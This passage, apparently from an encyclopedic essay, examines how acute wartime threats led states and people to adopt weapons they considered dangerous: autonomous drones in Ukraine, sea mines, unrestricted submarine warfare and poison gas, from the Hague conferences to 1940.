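# How wartime threats override long-term caution about dangerous autonomous technologies

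## What it means for a threat to override caution

Governments, armies and engineers sometimes build weapons that they believe will be dangerous in the long run, because they fear losing a war without them. Examples include sea mines, poison gas, the atomic bomb and drones that steer themselves. Nazar Bigun, a young Ukrainian physicist, writes terminal guidance software for such drones. It steers a drone through the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen, so the drone can still hit after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Bigun told The New York Times in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), "I think we created the monster," but he has continued the work.

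Building weapons during an invasion and worrying about weapons are both common. The puzzle is how one person does both at once, and whether anyone acts on the worry after the war ends.

### Override and two things that look like it

An override happens when someone under threat adopts a technology they still believe is dangerous. The threat must be acute, meaning that the decision-maker sees a danger of defeat or destruction within months or a few years. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, described such a threat when he told The New York Times that the country had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. The threat usually overrides a restraint, meaning a limit on building, holding or using a weapon that is set by treaty, policy, contract or custom.

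Some people who build alarming weapons were never cautious about them. A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade told the same newspaper that everybody thinks he is making Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He replied that the job is like climbing the Empire State Building, and that his side is still on the first floor. He may well be right, but either way he has little fear to override, at least about the drones he has now.

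Some people talk themselves out of their earlier fear. A scientist who called a weapon monstrous in peacetime may decide, a month into a war, that the risk was always overblown. This is ordinary learning if new evidence changed the scientist's mind, but closer to wishful thinking if only the war did. An outsider will struggle to tell wishful thinking from an override, because the scientist builds the weapon in both cases.

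The difference matters once the threat has passed, because only someone who still thinks the weapon is dangerous has a reason to want the limit back. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the person said before, during and after the threat, and the record is often thin, as it is for Bigun. He made his remark about the monster when his software was already at the front, so it is good evidence that he fears the technology now but weak evidence that he feared it when he began. The statement that survival had overridden his worry about attacks on civilians is also the reporter's wording, not a quotation from him.

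### Autonomous weapons, and why a mine can be one

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) gives a widely used definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." A weapon that can do this is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has picked, though its software may track the target, time the shot and home in. Bigun's software is semi-autonomous because the pilot puts a cursor on the vehicle and approves the attack.

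When an operator picks a group, it can be unclear whether a person has selected each target in it. The Pentagon's wording counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a proper selection, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, the wording does not settle whether a person selected those targets. The wording may also change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

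The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, states this explicitly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). According to the ICRC, a person switches the weapon on, and it later strikes when a sensor reading matches a "target profile", which can be as crude as a weight or a magnetic signal. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison describes this as the vehicle or the victim triggering the strike. The user does not know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

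A mine fits that description. Someone lays it and leaves, and it may explode months later when a person steps on it or a ship sails over it, so the ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Arguably, though, selecting a target means telling it apart from other things, and a simple contact mine explodes at whatever touches it. The Department of Defense avoids the argument by excluding mines from its directive. On the broad reading, an old contact mine is an autonomous weapon and Bigun's drone is not, because the ICRC leaves out weapons that only lock on to a target defined beforehand. Both definitions depend on whether a person chose the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

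### Military necessity and supreme emergency

Military necessity is the principle in the law of war that allows the measures an army needs to defeat its enemy, provided that no rule forbids them. *Out of the loop*, a legal article on autonomous weapons, describes the law as a balance between military necessity and humanity, meaning the interest in limiting harm. States set that balance when they write a rule, so a commander cannot plead necessity for breaking a ban unless the rule itself leaves room for it. Some rules do leave room, such as the Department of Defense's provision allowing its deputy secretary to waive the senior review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need".

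To claim a supreme emergency is to claim that one may break the rules. The phrase comes from Winston Churchill, who used it to describe Britain's plight in 1939, as Lowy points out in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*. The philosopher Michael Walzer built a doctrine on it in his book *Just and Unjust Wars*, which requires the danger to be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". The likely loss of a border province next week would not qualify because it is not that kind of danger, and neither would a threat to a whole people that might arrive in thirty years, because it is not imminent.

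Walzer's central example of the doctrine is the British bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians. He hesitantly defends it only for the early part of the war, when a Nazi victory looked close. He condemns the later bombing, which made up most of the campaign and continued for years after the emergency had passed.

The main objection is that the doctrine is too vague to restrain the people who invoke it, because they also judge whether its conditions hold. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, a philosophical article, calls Walzer's view vague and unacceptable as it stands, but finds the critics' alternatives unattractive too. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, raises a related difficulty in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*: if the idea applies neutrally, the enemy may use it too. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies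 that the doctrine covers only nations fighting a just war, and only attacks necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. These limits make the doctrine less vague, but they don't do as much to solve the problem of governments judging their own case, since most governments at war believe their war is just, and a frightened one is in a poor position to judge what is necessary.

Both ideas concern what people are permitted to do, whereas "override" only describes what they did. Many overrides would fail Walzer's test, since an acute threat can be a threat of ordinary defeat. Walzer is also concerned with a different harm, the killing of enemy civilians during the war, while the long-term danger of a technology may fall on anyone, including the side that built it.

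### A worked example

A person can believe a weapon is dangerous and still, without contradiction, decide to build it. Some invented numbers help to show how. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of losing a war, and a new weapon would cut that to 30%. If defeat would do 100 units of harm, the weapon prevents 10 units of expected harm. But it also adds a 5% chance of a later disaster that would do 300 units of harm, which adds 15 units of expected harm. A decision-maker who has no rival and bears all the harm from the disaster would refuse to build the weapon, because 15 is more than 10.

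Now suppose a rival has an 80% chance of creating the same danger anyway. Refusing prevents the danger only in the other 20% of cases, so the harm due to the state's own choice is 20% of 15, or 3, and the state builds. Governments reason this way in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, reports that senior defence officials have stated that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

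Suppose instead that there is no rival, but only a third of the later harm would fall on the state that decides. The rest would fall on other countries or on people not yet born. If the state counts only its own share, the harm it counts is 5, so it again decides to build.

An exaggerated threat can have the same effect. The weapon in the example removes a quarter of the risk of defeat. A government that wrongly believes this risk is 80% will expect the weapon to lower it to 60%. It will build the weapon because that gain of 20 exceeds the later danger, which it still puts at 15. Any estimate of the risk above 60% would lead to the same decision. If the weapon instead cut the risk by ten points whatever the starting level, exaggerating the odds of defeat would not change the decision. The government would have to exaggerate the harm of defeat, for example by rating it at 160 instead of 100.

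| Situation | Gain the decision-maker sees | Cost the decision-maker counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, bears all the harm | 10 | 15 | Refuse |
| Rival has an 80% chance of creating the danger anyway | 10 | 3 | Build |
| Bears a third of the harm | 10 | 5 | Build |
| Believes the risk of defeat is 80% | 20 | 15 | Build |

The argument about the rival is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the danger is no greater when two states build the weapon than when one does, and that the rival's plans do not depend on one's own. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of building the weapon if it expects the other state to build, and a 20% chance if it does not. Holding back then leaves an expected loss of 3, while building brings the full 15. The difference of 12 is more than the gain of 10, so the right answer is to refuse. The decision depends on the chance that the rival builds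 if one holds back, which nobody can observe while both sides are racing.

With these numbers, a state will build if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to build. If two states both think this, both will build, and if their weapons then cancel out, each has the same chance of defeat as before and faces a new danger. Two states that trust each other a little more will both hold back. This is reciprocity, in which each side keeps a limit only as long as its enemy does. Reciprocity doesn't restrain a state that bears only a third of the harm, however. That state gains 10 from building and suffers 5 in harm, so it will build even when it is certain that its rival won't.

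Each decision to build in the table counts as an override because the decision-maker still believes there is a 5% chance of a loss of 300. Someone who had persuaded himself that the danger was smaller might have cut the 5% to 1%. His expected cost would then be 3, the same figure the rival argument gives, and he would build the same weapon, but he would not be overriding his caution.

### Getting a limit back

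Reversibility is how fully a limit can be restored once the threat has passed. It has four parts: use, stockpiles, know-how and written rules. Use can end fastest, because a government can order its forces to stop, provided they obey. Stockpiles take longer because somebody has to find, count and destroy the weapons, and a rival will want to check. Know-how may never be reversed, because engineers remember what they have learned and software is especially easy to spread. The New York Times reports that many of the Ukrainian systems that still let a human override them are cheap, and that talented coders anywhere could copy and modify them.

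Written rules don't always change along with the other three. A treaty can stay in force throughout a war in which its members break it, and a government can abandon a ban and then never use the weapon. Judging by the texts alone would give the wrong answer in both cases.

Hopes about reversibility also affect the decision to build. A government that sees an even chance of retiring the weapon before it does any lasting harm will halve the expected harm from 15 to 7.5, which is less than 10. "Only for the duration of the war" is therefore a real argument, but only if the danger comes from the part that can be undone. If the danger lies in the know-how, scrapping the stockpile takes little or nothing off the 15. The ICRC, which is campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, warns that without one, current patterns in their research, development and use may become difficult to reverse. This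 is a forecast, though the ease of copying software gives it some support.

Limits that broke are much easier to notice than limits that held, because historians write about the weapons armies used and seldom about those they left alone. The ICRC lists the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, on certain exploding bullets, and a later protocol on blinding lasers among the most effective bans. States agreed to both before the weapons were in wide use, and few people outside the field could name either. A collection of famous wartime cases will therefore make restraint look weaker than it is. It would also be a mistake to assume that every ban that held is strong. It is hard to think of a state that faced defeat because it lacked a blinding laser, so that ban may never have been seriously tested. The best evidence about restraint comes from cases in which a state had the weapon, feared defeat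 and still did not use it.

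## Sea mines and submarines, 1907–1945

A contact mine is a steel case containing explosive and enough air to make it float. A cable ties it to a weight on the seabed and holds it a few metres below the surface. In a common early design, soft lead horns stick out of the case, each with a glass tube of acid inside. When a ship bends a horn, the glass breaks, the acid activates a small battery, and the current sets off the charge.

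Some earlier sea mines needed a person to set them off. Burns's *Naval Sea Mines to 1919* describes sixteenth-century Chinese charges that people on shore detonated against pirates. Someone watching from the shore could let a fishing boat pass, which a contact mine cannot do.

Both sides laid many contact mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some drifted into waters where neutral ships traded. In 1907, 44 states met at the second Hague Peace Conference to write rules for war. According to Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences*, delegates from China, which had stayed out of the war, reported that their government still had to equip coastal ships to find and destroy loose mines two years after the peace. They said the mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese citizens doing peaceful work.

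The contact mine became the first self-acting weapon that states tried to limit, ninety years before the treaty banning anti-personnel land mines. This was largely because nobody had to forecast the danger, which had already reached people outside the war. In a 1906 letter published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the American government stated the principle that a country at war has no right to seek its own safety by means likely to injure neutrals who cannot protect themselves.

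### The rules of 1907 and the ways round them

The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII in October 1907. The convention requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Both rules require the safeguard to be built into the mine, so they don't depend on anyone's good behaviour once the mine is in the water. After a war, each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

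Britain had proposed much stricter rules, which would have banned all unanchored mines and allowed anchored ones only in the territorial waters of the countries at war or within ten miles of naval forts. Japan and China also supported stricter rules. The American position is less clear. Hull lists the United States among the states that found the draft too weak, while Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, reports that its delegate would accept only a few of the articles. The British position was humane, but it also suited a country with a huge merchant fleet and the strongest surface navy. Germany objected that strict rules would cripple small fleets, and wanted to be free to lay mines anywhere that naval operations were under way or likely.

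The rules on sea mines that survived had gaps. A limit on where navies could lay anchored mines won its first vote by 15 to 11, with 10 abstentions, but the committee dropped it because it kept only the articles that had won an absolute majority. A Colombian proposal to allow anchored mines only for coastal defence failed for the same reason, with 16 votes for and 15 against.

| Rule | Way round it |
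|---|---|
| Mines must become harmless after an hour adrift, or on breaking loose | States with older mines must convert them "as soon as possible", with no date |
| No mines off an enemy's coast with the sole object of stopping merchant ships | Claim a second object |
| Announce the danger zones once nobody is watching the mines | Wait until military needs permit it |
| All of the rules | They apply only if every country in the war has joined the convention |

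Britain's delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, told the conference that neutral ships would remain in danger on the high seas. He added that Britain would not treat an act as legitimate merely because the convention did not forbid it.

Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, the chief German delegate, replied that no one would lay mines except for military reasons "of an absolutely urgent character", and that conscience would be a sailor's surest guide. That reservation comes close to announcing an override in advance, and The Spectator (1907) thought it highly significant. Higgins was unconvinced by the appeal to conscience, since no state relies on conscience alone to protect life and property at home. Marschall made a better argument when he warned against rules that circumstances might make impossible to keep, because breaking them would weaken respect for law in general. The later history of the submarine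 partly supports that warning.

### Seventy thousand mines in the North Sea

Russia never signed the convention and was at war from the first days of August 1914, so the rules never formally bound anyone in the First World War. Mines sank around 586 Allied ships, by the count of Stanley (2020), a retired British commodore, and 214 minesweepers were also lost. Britain, which had argued for keeping mines close to shore, laid 95,899 of them in the North Sea, according to Marineforum, a naval magazine.

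By the spring of 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them, and many of the submarines reached the Atlantic by passing between Scotland and Norway. In 1918 the American and British navies tried to close that gap with the North Sea Mine Barrage, the largest minefield. It ran across open sea from Orkney to the Norwegian coast, where the British proposals of 1907 would have forbidden mines. Most of the mines were of a new American type. Each of these had a copper antenna above it, and a steel hull touching the antenna completed a circuit that fired the mine (Martin, 2017, *The Northern Barrage*).

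The encyclopedia entry *North Sea Mine Barrage* reports that the barrage contained 70,263 mines and cost $80 million. It estimates that the mines destroyed seventeen submarines, or one for about every 4,100 mines, though nobody knows the exact number. Josephus Daniels, the American navy secretary, still thought the barrage was well worth the money. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attacking the U-Boat* quotes him calling the failure to lay it earlier the greatest naval error of the war.

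The Americans laid their mines without knowing how to sweep them. In October 1918, while the war was still on, Rear Admiral Joseph Strauss asked his officers to find a way. The navy was already worrying about peacetime shipping while it used the weapon, which is fair evidence that it was overriding a fear it still had. A board of officers first proposed dragging wires behind wooden boats, because a steel sweeper could set off the mines. A suggestion from Ensign D. A. Nichols then led engineers to a safer method. They ran a current through a line towed behind the ship, which brought the steel hull to the same electrical potential as the mine's copper antenna, so contact between the two did not set off the mine.

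The sweeping took most of the spring and summer of 1919. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Sweeping the Northern Barrage* records that 84 American vessels took part and destroyed 20,711 mines. Eleven men died, and explosions damaged or destroyed 23 ships. British minesweeping that year needed 421 vessels and more than 15,000 men, according to the Wartime Memories Project.

The US Navy then announced that it had cleared the whole area. Martin, a historian employed by the navy, calls this wholly inaccurate. The sweepers had accounted for only 40 percent of the American mines, and Strauss assumed that the rest had already been destroyed. Many of those remaining mines floated ashore over the following years. Mines could be removed, but the work was slow and dangerous, and the navy did not finish it despite wanting to.

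### Why a submarine can hardly obey the old rule

At the first Hague conference, in 1899, before submarines mattered in war, Russia proposed a ban on submarine torpedo boats. Britain, Germany, Japan and others said they would agree if everyone did, so a few refusals were enough to release them all. Several smaller states refused because they saw the submarine as the rightful weapon of the weak, and the American delegate did not want to bind his government. *The Two Hague Conferences* records that a committee voted ten to nine in favour, but the conference dropped the matter.

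Submarines therefore came under the existing law for warships, often called cruiser rules. A warship could stop a merchant ship, search it and seize goods meant for the enemy. It could sometimes sink the ship, but only after putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety.

A surface cruiser could follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships. A submarine had few sailors to spare for a boarding party and no room for another ship's crew. It had to surface to give a warning, which exposed it to attack, and a single gun could sink it. Britain armed many of its merchant ships, so a submarine that stopped one risked being sunk. HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan* calls the old rules completely impractical for submarines, as Germany found out in the First World War.

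Germany had begun campaigns of sinking ships without warning before 1917, but had reined them in after American protests. By the winter of 1916 the British blockade had caused serious hunger in German cities, and victory on land looked remote. That December, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, head of the naval staff, argued for an unrestricted campaign in a memorandum. If submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month and scared off many of the neutral traders, he wrote, Britain would have to seek peace within five months, before the next harvest. He thought the United States might well join the war, but that its army would arrive too late to matter.

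Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had long resisted unrestricted submarine warfare because he feared it would bring the United States into the war. On 9 January 1917, at a conference with the Kaiser at Pless, he gave way to the military leaders without sharing their confidence, and the campaign began on 1 February. His case fits the pattern of wartime pressure overriding caution well, except that he feared a wider war within months rather than the long-term effects of submarines on the world.

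Holtzendorff was roughly right about the tonnage, as submarines sank well over 800,000 tons in April 1917, but he was wrong about what those losses would achieve. Britain organised its merchant ships into escorted convoys and kept fighting, and the United States declared war on 6 April. An argument from necessity depends on the weapon averting defeat, but the submarine campaign helped to cause Germany's defeat.

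### The London rules

After the war the naval powers wrote the old rule into agreements on submarines. A 1922 treaty would have allowed commanders who broke the rule to be tried, but France never ratified it. The powers then included the rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and repeated it in a 1936 protocol that Germany also joined. According to the text reproduced in Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021), a submarine may not sink a merchant ship without first moving its passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another ship is near enough, and the weather good enough, for the people in them to survive.

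The 1930 treaty left out the plan to prosecute offenders, as a defence lawyer at Nuremberg later pointed out in a speech published by Harvard Law School. It also protected armed merchant ships on the same terms as unarmed ones. Hyman Rickover, then a young American naval officer, warned in a 1935 article that this made the rule unworkable and that navies would ignore it. The political scientist James Legro later compared limits on submarine warfare, bombing and gas to see why some hold.

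### "Execute against Japan"

At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered, "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over this practice, and the 1930 treaty still bound it.

The timing suggests rage or panic. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, argues that it was neither. Holwitt, a US Navy submarine officer and historian, traces the decision through a year of preparation:

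- In December 1940 a new war plan let fleet commanders declare zones closed to merchant ships. They could capture ships there, but not sink them.
- In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those zones.
- In March a memorandum from the Naval War College recommended unrestricted warfare. The navy's General Board, a panel of senior advisers, rejected it, but Stark kept it.
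- By September Stark and his chief planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, had decided to start as soon as war broke out, without waiting for Japan to break the law first.
- On 27 November Stark told Hart directly that the permission would come as soon as fighting began.

Stark issued the order without waiting for grounds to call it a reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act done to answer an enemy's unlawful act. Reprisal was the usual excuse for unrestricted submarine campaigns. Stark could have cited the *Cynthia Olson*, an unarmed American merchant ship that a Japanese submarine sank within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor. But Washington probably didn't know about the sinking yet, and the order did not depend on it.

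The HistoryNet review accepts most of this account and disputes two points, neither of which weakens the case that this was a plan. Holwitt believes that Hart issued his order more than three hours before Stark's, but the reviewer found from the message form and the fleet's war diary that Hart's came afterwards. Holwitt also found no document showing that Stark discussed the decision with President Roosevelt or the navy secretary, and concludes that the admirals acted without civilian authority. The reviewer is less willing to rule out a conversation, because Roosevelt followed the navy closely and valued deniability.

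Holwitt thinks the plan was necessary as well. The United States meant to defeat Germany first and meanwhile hold Japan back by cutting off its trade, and Japan could not fight without imported supplies. Prewar doctrine barred submarines from even trying to stop a merchant ship sailing alone, in case it was armed. Japan did not organise regular convoys until March 1944, so most of its ships sailed alone, and a navy that followed this doctrine would have had to let many of them go. This is a strong argument that restraint would have hurt the American war effort, but weaker evidence that the United States faced defeat without the campaign. Holwitt claims only that the war might have lasted far longer and never been decisively resolved.

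The American case also suggests how a government can override its caution without any one person feeling torn. Wisecup (2010), in a review of *Execute Against Japan*, notes that Stark knew the State Department would never consent to unrestricted warfare, so he decided not to raise the question before the war. The officials most likely to object never had to weigh their objection against the threat. When the navy reissued its rulebook in April 1944, after more than two years of sinking ships without warning, it still required submarine commanders to obey the 1930 treaty.

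### What the campaign did

The submarines began badly, mostly because their torpedoes often ran too deep or failed to explode, a problem the navy did not largely fix until October 1943. By the end of the war they had sunk 201 warships and 1,113 merchant ships. The merchant ships totalled about 4.8 million tons; Japan had started the war with about 6.3 million. Holwitt reports that 27,000 of Japan's 122,000 merchant sailors died, and that the blockade left much of the population hungry. About 3,500 of the 16,000 Americans who served at sea in submarines also died in the campaign. After the surrender, Japan's cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat.

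Commanders had no new rule to replace the one that had been dropped. Slade Cutter, one of the most successful commanders, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, found no survivors and was disgusted. He asked Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him, "let your conscience be your guide." Marschall had given the same answer in 1907, and it worked poorly, as Higgins had expected. Cutter left fishing boats alone from then on, but other commanders kept sinking them.

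In January 1943, after his submarine sank the transport *Buyo Maru*, Dudley Morton had gone further and ordered his crew to fire on the survivors and their lifeboats, reasoning that every soldier who got ashore might kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war from the British army. In all, 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died from the sinking, the shooting, fighting among the survivors, or drowning. Nobody censured Morton. Holwitt blames the navy for not stating limits, and that seems fair, though Morton's hatred of the enemy was unusual and few commanders followed his example.

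### The judgment on Dönitz

Germany also had the London rules in its own regulations when the Second World War began, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* notes. Within months Karl Dönitz, the commander of its submarines, ordered his crews not to rescue survivors. His explanation, quoted by Nuremberg.media, was a plain case for an override: "The enemy began the war in order to destroy us, so nothing else matters."

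The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Doenitz after the war, partly for breaking the 1936 London protocol. His lawyer sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. According to a statement quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, the lawyer wanted to show that the American navy had interpreted the London rules the same way as the German navy, and that the German campaign was therefore legal. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day of the war.

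The judges did not accept that this made the campaign legal. In the judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, they declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on British armed merchant ships, because Britain had told its merchant crews to report submarines and, if possible, ram them. But they found that sinking neutral ships on sight in declared zones broke the protocol, as did the orders against rescue. The defence argued that stopping to rescue people endangered the submarine. The judges replied that a commander who cannot rescue a ship's crew must let the ship go.

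The Nuremberg judges upheld the strictest reading of the rule but did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law. They cited Nimitz's answers about American submarine warfare and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes. The outcome was fair to him, since the winners had done the same thing, but it gave future commanders reason to expect that a breach would go unpunished if both sides committed it.

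### The rules since 1945

The London protocol has no expiry date and is still in force, but its rule now protects fewer ships. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, an unofficial guide to the law of war at sea by legal and naval experts, restates the rule but lists merchant ships that a navy may attack without warning. These include ships that sail in convoy with warships, carry military materials or have guns able to damage a warship. Such exceptions would have covered a large part of the shipping that submarines sank between 1939 and 1945. Japan's armed forces, for example, had taken over almost two-thirds of the country's merchant fleet.

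The rule has also had few occasions to apply since 1945. No navy has fought a large submarine campaign against merchant ships since then, and the best-known submarine attacks, on an Indian frigate in 1971 and an Argentine cruiser in 1982, hit warships, which the rule does not protect. Unrestricted sinking stopped because the war ended, and no major naval power has since had a strong reason to resume it. An article in E-International Relations instead argues that states used submarines freely at first and then learned restraint, and it cites this as grounds for optimism about autonomous weapons. Nimitz expected that the United States would probably return to unrestricted sinking in a future naval war, and Holwitt doubts that the commander of a nuclear submarine would give up concealment to stop and search a freighter.

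The mine convention, despite its gaps, has arguably had more effect. The states that signed it in 1907 meant it to last seven years, until a third peace conference could improve it, but that conference never met and the convention stayed in force. Its wording covers only contact mines, not the many modern mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field. Even so, the International Court of Justice relied on the convention's principles in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for mining Nicaraguan harbours in 1984 without warning shipping. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case.

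## Poison gas, used in one world war and withheld in the next

The 1899 Hague Peace Conference failed to agree on submarines but restricted poison gas, which no army yet had. States that joined its *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* gave up projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between members and lapsed if a non-member joined the fighting. France and Germany were members, and Britain joined in August 1907, as Foreign Office (1907) letters record. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no logic in sparing men from gas while navies could drown hundreds of sailors with a torpedo.

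*Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) points out three loopholes in the declaration, which did not cover irritants such as tear gas, gas released from something other than a projectile, or gas shells that also scattered shrapnel. A separate convention signed at the same conference banned "poison or poisoned arms", so a government that relied on these loopholes had a case, though a weak one.

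### Chlorine at Ypres

Germany had planned for a short war. By the end of September 1914 its advance on Paris had failed, both sides were digging trenches, and the British blockade threatened Germany's supply of Chilean saltpetre, which it needed for explosives. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) describes how the army turned to gas. Max Bauer, an officer at headquarters, probably first suggested chemical weapons to Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff. The army tried a sneezing powder, which had no effect, and then a tear-gas shell, which failed on the Eastern Front because the liquid barely evaporated in the cold. Falkenhayn then decided to use lethal gases.

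Fritz Haber, who ran a chemistry institute in Berlin and had invented a way of making ammonia from the air, proposed chlorine. It is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches. Haber would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army was short of them, so he suggested releasing it from steel cylinders in the front line. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online credits Falkenhayn with the cylinders instead. The cylinders also fell outside the wording of the declaration.

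On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front and released 150 tons of chlorine. The wind had spoiled seven earlier attempts. Friedrich and James give the reported toll as about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured. Allied propagandists claimed 5,000 dead, a figure historians generally reject. The defenders panicked and the Germans captured 60 guns and a large area, but German headquarters had doubted that gas would work and had no reserves ready to exploit the gap.

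Many senior German officers detested the idea of using gas. General Berthold von Deimling, whose troops carried out the attack, wrote in his memoirs that poisoning men like rats repelled him, but that capturing Ypres might have decided the campaign. He called war "self-defense that knows no rules". If he remembered his feelings correctly, military need overrode his revulsion. But he published the book in 1930, after he had become a pacifist and had good reason to stress his scruples.

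Haber is by far the more famous of the two, but he probably had no such fear to override. He argued that gas would break the deadlock and shorten the war, sparing millions of men from artillery and machine guns. He also thought it more humane than bullets and shrapnel, because it killed a smaller share of the people it injured and did not mutilate them. He defended gas in lectures after the war and never expressed regret. His wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, called chemical warfare a "perversion of science" and shot herself shortly after the attack, according to the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*.

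In 1917 Haber warned General Erich Ludendorff that using mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies could copy it and retaliate. Germany first fired it that July, and by the autumn of 1918 the French and British were both firing it back.

### Five months to retaliation

Before Ypres, a few people warned that the Allies would copy the weapon. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army, pointed out that the wind on the Western Front usually blew towards the German lines.

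The British commander in France asked London for gas within a day of the attack. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that he had to consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". Kitchener wrote this before the decision, so it is much better evidence than Deimling's memoirs that the wartime threat overrode caution. The cabinet took several meetings to agree. Meanwhile the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the king that the Germans had perhaps not broken the literal terms of the Hague agreement, since they had released the gas from cylinders.

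Britain released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, and some of it drifted back over British troops. The British also fired gas from a new mortar, and Schmidt concludes that this made Britain the first country to violate the literal terms of the declaration. A German parliamentary committee later blamed France, whose soldiers had fired irritant grenades in August 1914.

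Armies fired about 66 million gas shells during the First World War. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of the ammunition German artillery fired and 20 to 35 percent of what French, British and American artillery fired. The usual estimate, from a count published in 1937, is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the number of victims much lower, at about half a million. Even by the higher estimate, gas caused less than 1 percent of the war's military deaths.

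Gas did not decide the war either. British troops had crude protection against chlorine within three weeks of Ypres and good masks by early 1917. After that, gas mainly exhausted soldiers, slowed gunners and filled hospitals. Friedrich and James judge that gas gave little advantage to either side once both had it, and they attribute the end of the war to Germany's economic collapse. This matches the worked example in which two rivals both build weapons that cancel out.

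### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loopholes about projectiles by banning the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, whatever the delivery method. Members could still make and store gas, and nobody would inspect them. France, the Soviet Union and Britain joined with reservations that bound them only towards other members and released them if an enemy or its allies used gas first. For these countries the protocol was therefore a reciprocal promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975.

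Governments prepared for the Geneva Protocol to be broken. In 1920 the British cabinet secretly accepted advice that a nation unprepared for gas warfare risked "sudden and irretrievable disaster". Porton Down, the army's gas research station, had 23 scientists in 1922 and 152 by 1938. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all pledged to keep the protocol, but none trusted the others to do so for long.

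### The invasion beaches, June 1940

On 15 June 1940, Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed using poison gas before Germany did. His army had returned from Dunkirk without most of its equipment, and France was about to surrender. His memorandum, quoted in The Herald, recommended spraying gas from aircraft onto German invasion troops as they crowded ashore, where he thought it would have a wider effect than high explosives. He argued that Britain should not hesitate "at a time when our National existence is at stake". This was a plea of supreme emergency, and a stronger one than most because his targets were soldiers.

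Dill's own colleagues objected. The Director of Home Defence wrote that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its word for a minor tactical surprise, and that German retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. Major General Henderson, who worked for Dill, told him that some people "would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won".

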